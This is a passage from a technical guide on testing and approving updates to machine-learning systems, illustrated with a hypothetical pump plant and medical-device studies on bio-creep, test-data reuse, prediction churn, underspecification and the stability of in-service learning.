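This is lowest, at 88 units, when reviews are about four and a half months apart. Reviewing every three months costs 96 units and every six months costs 92, so the choice between them matters little. Annual reviews would cost 133. These costs are large compared with the 160 units a month that the model was supposed to save, and a plant with only 100 pumps might reasonably decide that a learned system isn't worthwhile.

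### Which version to compare an update with

A retrained candidate must still beat the plant's original routine; otherwise, the plant should return to that routine. The candidate should also perform about as well as the approved version, or better. Both versions must run on the same records, because some years are easier than others.

*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a paper on medical devices that keep changing, splits an apparent improvement into two parts. "Learning" is the difference between the new and old models' scores on the new data. "Potential" is the difference between the old model's scores on the new and old data, which is the change the plant would have seen without an update.

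Suppose the approved pump model caught 80 per cent of failures on last year's records and the candidate catches 84 per cent on this year's. That looks like a gain of 4 points. But a cold winter may have made failing bearings easier to spot, and the approved version might catch 86 per cent of this year's failures. Then

$$84 - 80 = \underbrace{(84 - 86)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{(86 - 80)}_{\text{potential}}$$

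and the update has made the model 2 points worse. The paper's third measure, "retention", takes account of how well the new model does on earlier data. At the plant, this might reveal that a model retrained on two mild years has forgotten what happens in a heatwave.

The plant can make these comparisons only if it can still run old versions of the system. It should keep every approved version in working order, together with the code that prepares that version's inputs. This also lets the plant go back to an earlier version quickly if an update goes wrong.

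### Bio-creep

No finite test can prove that a candidate is exactly as good as the approved version, so testers use a non-inferiority test to check whether they can be confident that it is worse by no more than a fixed margin. Smaller margins require more data. Suppose two equally good pump models disagree on 10 per cent of failures. Testers would need about 250 failures, or a year of records, for a four-in-five chance of showing that one model is no more than 5 percentage points less sensitive than the other. For a margin of 2 points, they would need about 1,500 failures, or more than six years of records.

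So the plant might well accept a 5-point margin, but a 5-point drop in sensitivity means one more missed failure a month, which costs 100 units. Two updates that each used the whole margin would together cost 200 units, more than the 160 that the first candidate saved, even though both had passed their tests.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next generation of trials. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains that regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the old one's effect. If three successive drugs each preserved exactly half of their predecessor's effect, the last would have an eighth of the original effect. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority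 margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the same concern about stents and valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation.

The usual remedy is to tie the margin to the original evidence. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the trials that compared the reference drug with a placebo. For the pumps, the equivalent is the original inspection routine.

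### Six approval policies in simulation

Software is much easier to change than a drug, so bio-creep could happen much faster. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer proposing one update after another. They scored each version on sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves alone). An update was acceptable if it was no more than 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one.

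The comparison covered six policies. The two extremes are approving every update and never updating. Two others test each candidate at the usual 5 per cent error level, one against the original version and the other against the latest approved version.

The last two policies control errors over the whole series of updates. The simpler one counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* version approved earlier. It keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Each candidate's tests use up part of this error budget, which becomes available again when the tests drop out of the window. An even split of the budget allows each candidate about a 1.3 per cent chance of being wrongly approved, so the tests are much stricter than usual.

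Comparing a candidate with many old versions does not use extra budget, because the policy starts with the oldest version and stops at the first comparison the candidate fails, a procedure statisticians call gatekeeping. Each candidate can also be tested at several time points as more data come in. The second controlled policy works similarly but adds budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark, so a developer with a good record can update faster.

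In the first simulation, the developer proposed models that slowly got worse. Each was 0.025 worse than the approved version on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, with the measure that worsened alternating from one model to the next. Every candidate was therefore acceptable compared with the latest version, but two approvals in a row lowered both measures by 0.0125. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times, each for 200 time points.

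The policy that compared candidates only with the latest version approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell to 0.715. The version that was never updated stayed at 0.788. Both controlled policies and the policy that compared candidates with the original version approved about one update each and ended at about 0.78. This suggests that any fixed reference point would have prevented most of the loss in sensitivity in this case.

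The table includes three other simulations. It gives sensitivity at the end of the run for the first two simulations in the table and average sensitivity over the run for the last two, because in those the policies differed mainly in how quickly they approved good updates.

| Policy | Slow decline, at end | Alternating improvement and decline, at end | Growing training data, average | Large improvements, average |
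|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Compare with the original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Compare with the latest | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Error budget with rewards | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

No policy was best in every simulation. When candidates alternately improved and declined, comparing them with the latest version did best, narrowly ahead of the controlled policies. Comparing them with the original did badly because, once the approved version was much better than the original, a candidate could lose most of that progress and still pass. When candidates were nearly always good, approving everything did best because caution only caused delay. Never updating was the worst policy in three of the four simulations.

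The controlled policies also failed badly in one test. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated models whose ranking changed over time, so that a candidate could be worse on average but better at times. The policy with the simple error budget approved some of these candidates and ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for never updating. The policy's guarantee assumes that the ranking of versions stays roughly constant. A pump model retrained in summer could easily look better than the approved version in July and worse in January, so the plant's test records should cover at least one full year.

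Any automatic policy can also run for only a limited time. An infinitely long window would use up the budget and let almost no update pass, but with a shorter window, the policy never adds up its errors over many years. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore suggest that experts could carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

This is a sensible division of work, although their simulations did not test it. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* describes a similar schedule for gas-turbine repair, in which the models retrain regularly between the experts' revisions of the manual. The pump plant probably shouldn't wait two years between expert reviews, because with a 60 per cent catch rate the average fault would stay live for 28 months. It could keep its six-monthly expert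 reviews and do the full re-examination, with every old version and every rule, only every second year.

### When conditions keep changing

The failure under changing rankings led to a different approach. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, starts from the observation that the best policy depends on how stable the world is and how good the developer is, and nobody knows either in advance. Her method runs several approval policies side by side and gradually shifts weight to those whose approved models do best. After each period, a policy's weight changes according to

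$$w_{\text{new}} \propto w_{\text{old}} \times e^{-\lambda \times \text{loss}}$$

where λ sets how fast the method learns. In her simulations λ was about 1.6. At that rate, if one policy's loss is 0.1 a period and another's is 0.3, the better policy has about 25 times the weight of the other after ten periods.

One of the policies always abstains. It uses no model and incurs a fixed loss, for example by sending the patient to a human expert. Because this policy is always available, the method can guarantee that the average loss stays below the loss from abstaining plus a margin, as long as conditions change by no more than a set amount in each period. At the pump plant, abstaining would mean returning to the old inspection routine at 758 units a month.

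Feng tested four kinds of change over 50 periods. Repeated statistical tests worked well when the population was stable and poorly when it shifted just after each approval. A policy designed for hostile conditions worked well under those shifts but poorly when the population was stable. The learning method, which chose among 12 policies, matched or beat the best of the four fixed policies every time.

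The results on real data were less dramatic. On ten years of intensive-care records, the loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Retraining the model every quarter and approving every version lowered the average loss to 0.075, while the learning method and repeated tests averaged about 0.08. Blind approval did best here, though Feng considers it too risky in practice. On online reviews from 2008 to 2018, where the model predicted a customer's star rating from the text, the unchanged model's loss rose from 0.85 to 1.15, and repeated tests did best.

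The pump plant probably doesn't need such an elaborate method, and with 20 failures a month the weights would take a long time to settle. But these results are a strong argument against treating refusal as the safe choice, since refusing every update keeps the approved version's faults and lets its performance drift.

### Bio-creep in recent updates

Published accounts of real updates are still rare. In 2022, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* reported that updates to clinical prediction models had generally been one-off and ad hoc. Since then, the FDA's change control plans have given companies a reason to test updates in a planned way, and a few results have appeared.

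*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports an update to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from CT scans. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if any of these are missing. On the same 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the second version easily passed the non-inferiority test.

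The margin in that test was 10 percentage points, which is wide for a system that catches only 41 per cent of cases. To protect against bio-creep, the plan compared the update with the FDA-authorised version and required the update to meet the original device's absolute targets, including a sensitivity above 30 per cent.

Afdideh and colleagues provide a case in which real data came close to producing bio-creep. Besides the sepsis model, they applied their approval system to a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. They retrained this model 12 times as new scans arrived and scored each version on a fixed test set by its overlap with experts' outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1. The seventh version scored 0.742, and the next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698.

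The system required each candidate to do at least as well as the last released version, so it rejected all five. If it had allowed a drop of just over 0.019, it would have approved the eighth version, used that as the new reference, and then approved the other four. The last of them was 0.044 below the seventh version. Comparing candidates with the best earlier version would have stopped this decline, but checking only that they stayed within 0.05 of the original reference of 0.726 would not have.

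However, the rejected versions may not have been worse for current patients. On newly arrived scans, the versions tested this way scored between 0.900 and 0.931, compared with 0.892 for the seventh. Perhaps the new scans were easier, or the fixed test set no longer resembled the scans coming in. Running the seventh version on the new scans would have helped to settle this. When a candidate is worse on old records but better on recent ones, the pump plant's experts should identify which kinds of pump explain the difference before the board decides.

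European companies may soon be able to use change plans for medical devices more widely, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. The EU AI Act does not specify how much detail is needed, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A narrow plan makes gradual decline easier to control, but it may encourage manufacturers to leave an ageing model unchanged.

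### Reusing the test records

All these comparisons assume that the test records are still a fair test, but they become a little less fair each time the plant uses them. Suppose the developers submit 20 candidates, none better than the approved version, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A candidate that passes by luck then becomes the approved version, with a score that overstates its performance.

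The risk of approving a bad update grows if developers learn from earlier test results. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who started with the best possible model, so that every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 small changes on the same 100 test cases and, whenever one passed, pushed further in the same direction. Although the developer saw only whether each change had passed, ordinary testing at a 10 per cent error level approved at least one inferior version in 75 per cent of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

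Developers rarely try to get a misleadingly good test result, but they can get one by accident if they work on whichever make of pump the last candidate got wrong.

The simplest remedy is to use new records. The pump plant records about 120 failures every six months, and it can test each candidate on those records before releasing them for training. With so few failures, the margin would have to be fairly wide, so the plant might combine records from two or three periods that the developers have not yet seen.

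A hospital testing a system for a rare disease may have to reuse its test data. If so, it should tell the developers only whether a candidate passed, because detailed scores reveal much more about the test cases. It also needs a stricter threshold. The developers can react to each result in one of two ways, so 15 successive tests could lead to any of 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 comparisons. Dividing a 10 per cent error level equally among them would leave about 0.0003 per cent for each, and only a huge improvement could pass.

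Feng, Pennello and colleagues found less wasteful corrections. When a candidate passes, its share of the error budget moves to later tests. Their methods also account for the similarity between successive versions, since two nearly identical models do not have independent chances of passing by luck. In the most efficient method, the developer describes in advance exactly how they would update the model if they ignored the test results, and the correction is milder the more closely the real updates follow that plan. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases and a developer whose updates were mostly good, this method approved an average of 5.5 updates, compared with 2 under the equal division, and the final AUROC was 0.80 instead of 0.75.

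The Fibresolve update also reused its 300 patients, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Reusing them once, to test a single planned change, probably does little harm. If the company tests a fifth or sixth version on those patients, the results will be much less trustworthy.

The problem also arises in a newer form when developers use a language model as a judge to score many possible updates and submit the highest-scoring one. The winner's score is too high for the same reason as a lucky candidate's, and the update may also have become fitted to the judge's scoring. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that an AI judge may identify a promising change, but that manufacturers should document an independent clinical evaluation before making that change under a change plan. Neither the FDA's guidance on these plans nor its 2026 discussion paper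 specifies what evidence such an update needs.

The pump plant could also set aside about 200 past failures and use them only at the full re-examination every second year. If the approved version does much worse on these reserved failures than its recent test scores suggest, and earlier approved versions do not, the developers have probably been tuning the system to the regular tests.

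## Testing whether the learning is stable

Two versions of a model can get the same score on every set of test records even though chance determined many of their decisions. The two pump models that differed only in their random seed each cost the plant 800 units. Each model listed 165 pumps for removal, but only 90 pumps were on both lists.

The two models' losses are equal because their differences cancel out. If 12 of the 15 failures that each model caught are among the 90 shared pumps, each model catches three failures that the other misses and removes 72 healthy pumps that the other leaves in place. The six failing pumps on which they disagree are worth 600 units and the 144 healthy ones 288, so decisions worth 888 units depend on the seed. That is more than either model's entire monthly loss.

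### Four kinds of instability

A new seed can change decisions although nothing about the pumps or the records has changed, as the two models above show.

Retraining a model on new data changes how it decides certain cases. Some of these changes are improvements, because the new records contain new information, but others happen only because the new sample differs by chance from the old one. Retraining can also make the model worse at something it used to do well, such as recognising pumps that are about to fail in a heatwave.

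A system that learns in service can overcorrect. It might lower its vibration limit after a month with many failures and raise it after one with few. Failures vary by chance from month to month, so the limit could keep swinging, or the swings could grow.

Finally, a system's decisions can distort the data it next learns from, just as the mechanics' early removals made very strong vibration look safe.

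| Kind of instability | Performance test | Knowledge check | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed, different decisions | Shows nothing if the scores match | Shows a fault only if the tested version breaks a rule | Shows little unless reviewers compare two versions |
| Retraining flips decisions or loses a skill | Shows the net effect, and a lost skill only if the records include the old conditions | Shows a lost skill if a worked case covers it | Good chance, if reviewers examine the changed decisions |
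| In-service learning oscillates or diverges | Shows one moment, so only repeated tests reveal the swings | Applies only to the version tested, which may change the next day | Probably too slow to catch it |
| Decisions distort the next data | May reward the fault, because the test records contain the same distortion | Best chance, if a rule contradicts the distorted pattern | Some chance, if reviewers know how staff make the records |

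No study appears to have tested a deliberately unstable learner with all three checks, so this table is based on reasoning. The closest work is probably the bio-creep simulation by Feng and colleagues, which compared policies that approve updates based on performance alone.

Seed instability is the easiest of the four to miss because a gate normally tests one candidate, and a single version doesn't show what another seed would have produced.

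### Measuring how often decisions flip

The flip rate for a pump is the share of pairs of retrained models that disagree about it. If 3 of 10 retrained models say "remove" and 7 say "leave", then 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 47 per cent. If m of B models say "remove", the formula is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{m(B-m)}{B(B-1)/2}$$

With ten models, the highest possible value is 56 per cent, which occurs when they split five against five, so 47 per cent is close to the worst case.

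Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, used this measure alongside the prediction-interval width. The width is the range of one patient's predicted risks across all the retrained models, leaving out the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent.

One study compared several types of model, from a logistic regression with 6 parameters to a neural network with 33,841, starting with simulated patients whose true risks were known. It trained each type of model 100 times and ran every version on the same 10,000 test cases. One experiment drew new training data each time, while the other kept the data fixed and changed only the random seed.

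Average accuracy was nearly identical across the types of model. With 500 training cases and new data each time, it ranged from 72.4 to 73.8 per cent. With 5,000 training cases, every type scored between 74.0 and 74.1 per cent. The table shows how much the predictions varied for patients with a true risk of 40 to 50 per cent, just below the decision threshold of about 53 per cent.

| Training cases | What changed | Logistic regression: width in percentage points | Logistic regression: flip rate | Neural network: width in percentage points | Neural network: flip rate |
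|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Training data | 26.0 | 30.4% | 49.1 | 39.8% |
| 500 | Seed only | 0 | 0% | 13.7 | 6.2% |
| 5,000 | Training data | 8.1 | 10.4% | 15.4 | 15.5% |
| 5,000 | Seed only | 0 | 0% | 9.3 | 6.9% |

With 500 cases, the neural network's risk estimates for the same patient spanned 49 points when it was trained on new data and 14 points when the seed changed. With 5,000 cases, the ranges were 15 and 9 points. Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable, which seems too strong for 500 cases but more reasonable for 5,000.

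The logistic regression in the table has no seed effect because its fitting method always produces the same result. When Miller and Blume fitted a logistic regression in small random steps, as developers do with neural networks, changing the seed alone produced a width of 10.5 points with 5,000 training cases. So a small model can also be unstable if its training method is random.

They then used real records from GUSTO-I, an international trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, in which about 7 per cent of patients died within 30 days. The models again had similar average scores, and the neural network's predictions varied more than the logistic regression's in every condition. But much of the variation was among high-risk patients, far above the decision threshold of about 7 per cent. If a patient's predicted risk moves from 30 to 50 per cent, the decision doesn't change.

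The pump plant's 2 per cent threshold should make many of its high-risk predictions harmless in the same way. But the study covered only one clinical data set, GUSTO-I, and two families of models, so the plant should measure its own flip rates.

### Why equally good models behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but work in different ways. The data don't contain enough information to choose between these models, so which one training produces depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

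This could easily happen at the plant. If all the old pumps are in the hottest part of the building, no one can tell from the records whether age or heat makes them fail. One seed might produce a model that relies on age, and another seed might produce one that relies on heat. The two models would make the same predictions until the plant put a new pump in the hot area.

In one of several real cases, D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three network designs, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the main measure. They then changed the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Doctors tend to order extra tests at unusual hours for patients they are worried about, so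 a model can use the timing of a test as a clue. That clue reflects hospital routine more than the state of the patient's kidneys and may not work in another hospital.

Scores fell on the altered records and differed more between versions. The researchers compared two versions that differed only in their seed. The changes to the records flipped far more decisions in one than in the other, and mostly in different cases.

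The same problem appeared in ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Two versions were almost equally well calibrated on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type absent from that data. A clinic that bought the fifth type might therefore get a good or bad system depending on the random seed used in training.

Tests like these, which probe a model with specially chosen inputs, are called stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that designing them takes domain knowledge, and that a result applies only to the trained version tested, not to the method that produced it. The second conclusion is another reason to repeat the knowledge check after every retraining, even if the data and code are the same. They also found that passing one stress test often did not reliably predict passing another, so a version that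 obeys the vibration rule may still fail a temperature test.

Underspecification can also help the developers, who may be able to choose, from many equally accurate models, one that obeys the plant's rules. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained the kidney model without time stamps, and it scored just as well on ordinary test data.

### Flips caused by new training data

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied nine chemistry data sets in which models sort molecules or materials into two classes. For each data set, they trained ten models, each on a different bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample has as many rows as the original data, drawn at random with repeats allowed, so on average it leaves out about 37 per cent of the original rows.

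Across the 45 pairs of models for each data set, accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of individual predictions changed from one model to the other. Prastalo and Jablonka call this churn. On one data set, increasing the training records from 200 to 968 reduced churn only from 18.2 to 16.1 per cent.

Predictions were often least stable for rare cases. On the three most imbalanced data sets, predictions for the minority class were two to four times less stable than those for the majority class. In one of these data sets, 25.1 per cent of minority predictions flipped, compared with 8.2 per cent of majority predictions.

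Pump failures are much rarer than any class in these data sets, so an overall flip rate could be very misleading. The two pump models in the opening example disagree about 150 of 2,000 pumps, or 7.5 per cent. But 75 of the 165 pumps on each list, or 45 per cent, are missing from the other list. The plant should report both figures, as well as a separate figure for flips among failing pumps.

A workshop with limited capacity should also check how stable its ranking is. Prastalo and Jablonka compared the ten molecules that each model ranked highest. On average, 3 to 56 per cent of the molecules on either of two models' lists appeared on both, depending on the data set. The equivalent figure for the two pump lists is 90 out of 240, or 38 per cent.

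Real updates can also raise a model's overall score while making it worse on some questions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared old and new versions of two small language models on 2,000 exam questions. Cacioli asked each version every question ten times to separate real changes from randomness in its answers. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3 overall, but it was reliably better on 11.0 per cent of questions and reliably worse on 10.3 per cent. It was better at economics, law and psychology and worse at physics.

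Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but seemed to get worse at law. This is weaker evidence, because the number of questions on which it did worse was no larger than chance could produce. Cacioli also found that asking each question only once would have missed 42 per cent of the reliable changes between the two Llama versions. A plant that uses a language model to read repair notes should therefore run each test note through the model several times.

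The simplest protection against forgetting is to keep the old records in the training data. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites research on medical models which found that retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. Retraining on the full history takes more computing. The plant may still want to leave out records of pumps it has scrapped.

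### Proving that in-service learning settles

Aviation engineers had to think about unstable learning long before engineers in most other industries. By 2008 they had spent five decades developing controllers that adjust themselves in flight. Such a controller might keep a damaged aircraft flying, but a fault could make a healthy aircraft unflyable within seconds. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, wrote that the FAA had not certified any controller that truly learned in flight. Aircraft used gain scheduling instead, in which engineers work out settings for each speed and altitude in advance and the computer looks them up.

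A simple example shows how learning can go wrong. Imagine a pump system that recommends removal above a certain vibration limit and adjusts the limit every month. If the limit differs from its ideal value by an error e, and each update corrects a share k of that error, then

$$e_{\text{new}} = (1-k)\,e$$

The table starts with a limit that is 4 millimetres per second too high.

| Share corrected, k | Error after 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | Result |
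|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Settles |
| 1.8 | −3.2 | 2.6 | −2.0 | Oscillates, but slowly settles |
| 2.2 | −4.8 | 5.8 | −6.9 | Diverges |

A stability proof covers every starting point, while simulation covers only the ones tested. The usual method is to find a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every update lowers its value, the system must move towards the target. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, compare the function to the total energy of a physical system. A ball rolling in a bowl keeps losing energy to friction, so we know it will eventually stop at the bottom without calculating its exact path.

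For the vibration limit, the squared error works as a Lyapunov function:

$$V = e^2, \qquad V_{\text{new}} = (1-k)^2\,V$$

V falls whenever k is between 0 and 2, so the limit then settles from any starting point.

The proof depends on knowing how the real system responds. If the developers choose k = 0.8 but each adjustment has three times the effect they expected, the real value is 2.4 and the error grows. This is a serious problem in aviation, because damage changes how an aircraft responds to its controls. Jacklin points out that the proof may then be no guide to whether the controller is stable, although damage is one of the main reasons for wanting such a controller.

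The proof also does not guarantee that learning is fast enough. With k = 0.001, the vibration limit is certain to settle, but learning would correct only about 1 per cent of the error in a year. Jacklin and colleagues say that a system flying an aircraft may have only a few seconds to learn something useful.

Learning faster makes the system more sensitive to noise. If each month's evidence about the ideal limit is typically off by 1 millimetre per second, the limit will keep fluctuating by about 0.6 with k = 0.5, and by about 3 with k = 1.8. Jacklin describes a worse problem in flight controllers, whose signals barely change once they are close to the best settings. The learning algorithm may then start fitting sensor noise, which can make it diverge. Engineers can switch off learning when errors are small, or keep disturbing the controls slightly so that the algorithm has something to learn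 from, but the disturbances make the aircraft fly less well.

A useful proof is much harder to find for a neural network with thousands of weights. Such a network may settle on different answers depending on where it starts, and some of those answers may be bad. Jacklin thought it quite possible that Lyapunov proofs would never be enough for certification.

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report that the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy, concludes that testing alone can't provide enough assurance, because an adaptive system could learn far too many states to test. It recommends combining proofs with protection during use. Developers should state every assumption behind the proof and build monitors that check whether the assumptions still hold. They should also restrict each learned setting to a safe range and switch to a fallback if a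 setting leaves that range. The switch must be smooth, because a sudden change of settings can be dangerous.

The pump plant could apply the same ideas with little effort. It might keep the vibration limit between 4 and 8 millimetres per second, let it change by at most 0.2 millimetres per second a month, and return to the last approved value if the limit reaches either end of the range. This would give mechanics time to notice a problem, though it would not make the learning correct.

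An update that improves a model's accuracy on current cases can reduce it on later ones. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) compares two copies of a model, one that keeps an update and one that undoes it. Keeping the update raised accuracy by 0.23 percentage points on the current batch of cases but lowered it by 0.20 points on the next batch. These effects are small, but they show why the plant shouldn't judge an in-service update only by the cases that prompted it.

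### When decisions change the next training data

Feedback can make even a sensible retraining process oscillate. Suppose a plant has 100 pumps, each with a 6 per cent chance of failing in any month. Leaving them all in place costs an average of 600 units a month and removing them all costs 188, so the plant should remove them. But if it records every removed pump as healthy and retrains the model each month only on the latest records, its decision can alternate between removing all the pumps and leaving them all in place.

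After a month in which mechanics remove the pumps, the records show no failures, so under the next model the mechanics leave the pumps in place. Six pumps then fail, and under the following model the mechanics remove them again. The average cost is 394 units a month, about twice what it should be.

Training on the full history helps only partly, because the recorded failure rate is then 6 per cent multiplied by the share of months in which the pumps stayed in place. The model removes the pumps when this rate is above 2 per cent, so it ends up leaving them in place about one month in three, at an average cost of about 325 units. The solution is to count failures that mechanics caught in time, in the training records as well as the performance test.

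*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar loop in hospitals. A model predicts that a patient will probably be readmitted, staff arrange a follow-up, and the follow-up prevents the readmission, so the prediction looks wrong. A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. A high predicted risk of death may change how clinicians treat the patient, and if the patient dies as a result, the model looks right.

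Retraining does not always go wrong in this way. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, explains that repeated retraining settles if the model has little influence on its data. He argues that it can settle even when that influence is strong, provided that part of the outcome, which he calls a stable signal, doesn't depend on the model. Physical wear could be a stable signal for the pumps, but the plant loses it if it records every removed pump as healthy.

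Learning can also settle on a wrong answer. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* simulates a recommendation system whose positive decisions made an outcome 20 per cent more likely and whose negative ones 20 per cent less likely. The model started without bias, but its error grew for about 10,000 steps and then settled at about 0.2 for one group of users and −0.2 for the other. The retrained model predicted outcomes that its own decisions had altered, rather than what users would have wanted otherwise. By the end, it would have appeared very stable in a test that checked only for flips.

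In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions, so this kind of feedback is part of the method. It also occurs when a language model keeps training on its own text. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) investigates why such a model fails, using experiments that break the loop in different places. In one comparison, a frozen model writes all the text, so learning can't affect later training data. In another, a model reads the same saved, degraded text twice, first with learning on and then with it off. The researchers test every version on real text from an independent source.

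The plant can do something similar with the 200 pumps where mechanics make their own decisions to keep in practice. The system's decisions don't affect those pumps, so their records provide an independent test. The records include only about 24 failures a year, which is enough to reveal a large distortion but not a small one.

### A stability test for the pump plant

The developers could retrain the candidate 20 times, ten times with new seeds on the same records and ten times on bootstrap samples. The testers would run all 20 models on the ten test months and calculate flip rates for each group. Comparing the groups would show how much of the instability comes from the seed and how much from the choice of data.

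Ten retrainings give a useful average across thousands of decisions but only a rough result for any one pump. If 3 of 10 models output "remove" for a pump, the share among all possible retrainings could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. If a tenth of all possible models would give a different decision from the rest, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten retrainings will all give the same one.

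The testers should then weight the flips by cost, because many hardly matter. If p is a pump's average predicted risk across the retrained models, the costs behind the decision threshold give an expected cost of instability of roughly

$$\text{flip cost} = \sum_{\text{pumps}} \text{flip rate} \times \left|100p - 2(1-p)\right|$$

A pump with a flip rate of 47 per cent adds 0.07 units to this total if its risk is 2.1 per cent, and 3.9 units if its risk is 10 per cent.

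The plant still needs a limit for the total, and one reasonable benchmark is how consistent people are. Two mechanics could separately use the same readings to choose removals, and the testers could measure their disagreements the same way they measured the models'. If the mechanics' disagreements came to 90 units a month and the models' came to 120, the system would be less consistent than the people whose decisions it would replace. Hot pumps need a stricter rule. If the retrained models disagree about a hot pump, the plant should inspect it whatever the submitted candidate recommends.

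The developers must choose the seed for the submitted candidate before they see any test results. Otherwise they could train 20 versions and submit the one that happened to score best. Tests of whether a system treats groups of people equally have the same problem. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research showing that fairness measures vary substantially between training runs, and that people can "hack" them through choices in design and evaluation. The plant could check for a similar problem by comparing flip rates for different makes of pump.

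When testing an update, the testers should also replay old cases, such as failures in past heatwaves and pumps that failed soon after a flood. They should count newly missed failures separately from newly caught ones, because the total can improve even when the system has lost a skill. The precautions against reusing test records that Feng and colleagues studied also apply to these cases.

If the plant rolls back a faulty update, it must also mark the records from when that version was in use. Retraining on those records without correction may bring back the fault.

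These tests take little time for a small model. If training takes ten minutes, 20 retrainings take three hours and 20 minutes. For a model that takes a week to train, the plant might manage only one extra retraining, but even one is useful. When Prastalo and Jablonka used one extra retraining to rank predictions by how unstable they seemed, the top 30 per cent contained 48 to 83 per cent of all flips, depending on the data set. With ten retrainings, the top 30 per cent contained 58 to 100 per cent.

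Mechanics' time may be the larger burden. A mechanic who spends five minutes on each of 150 flipped decisions needs more than 12 hours, so the panel should start with the most expensive ones.

### Averaging several models

The developers can make decisions more stable by training several models and averaging their predicted risks. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging five models trained on different bootstrap samples (bagging) reduced churn by 40 to 54 per cent on all nine data sets without reducing accuracy. Averaging five models trained on the same sample with different seeds made no consistent difference.

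Miller and Blume's results help to explain why. With 500 training cases, the neural network's predictions had a width of 13.7 points when only the seed changed and 49.1 when the data changed. Variance scales with the square of the width, so seeds accounted for only about 8 per cent of it. Averaging over any number of seeds would therefore have left most of the instability. With 5,000 cases, seeds accounted for about 36 per cent of the variance, so averaging over them might help more when a model has plenty of data.

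Prastalo and Jablonka also propose training two networks together and penalising them when they disagree. For the same amount of computing, this typically reduced churn by a further 45 per cent compared with bagging two models. But the penalty needs careful tuning, because the setting that worked for small chemistry models reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on an image task that used a much larger, pretrained network.

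Averaging can't correct an error that all the models share. If the records make hot fluid look protective, all five models will probably learn that it is, and their average will be stable but wrong. D'Amour and colleagues also warn that averaging equally accurate models may improve stress-test results less than choosing one carefully, because some of them may perform badly in new conditions. The developers could first discard models that fail the knowledge check and then average the rest. The average is a new candidate, so it also has to go through the gate, and five networks are harder to verify formally than one.

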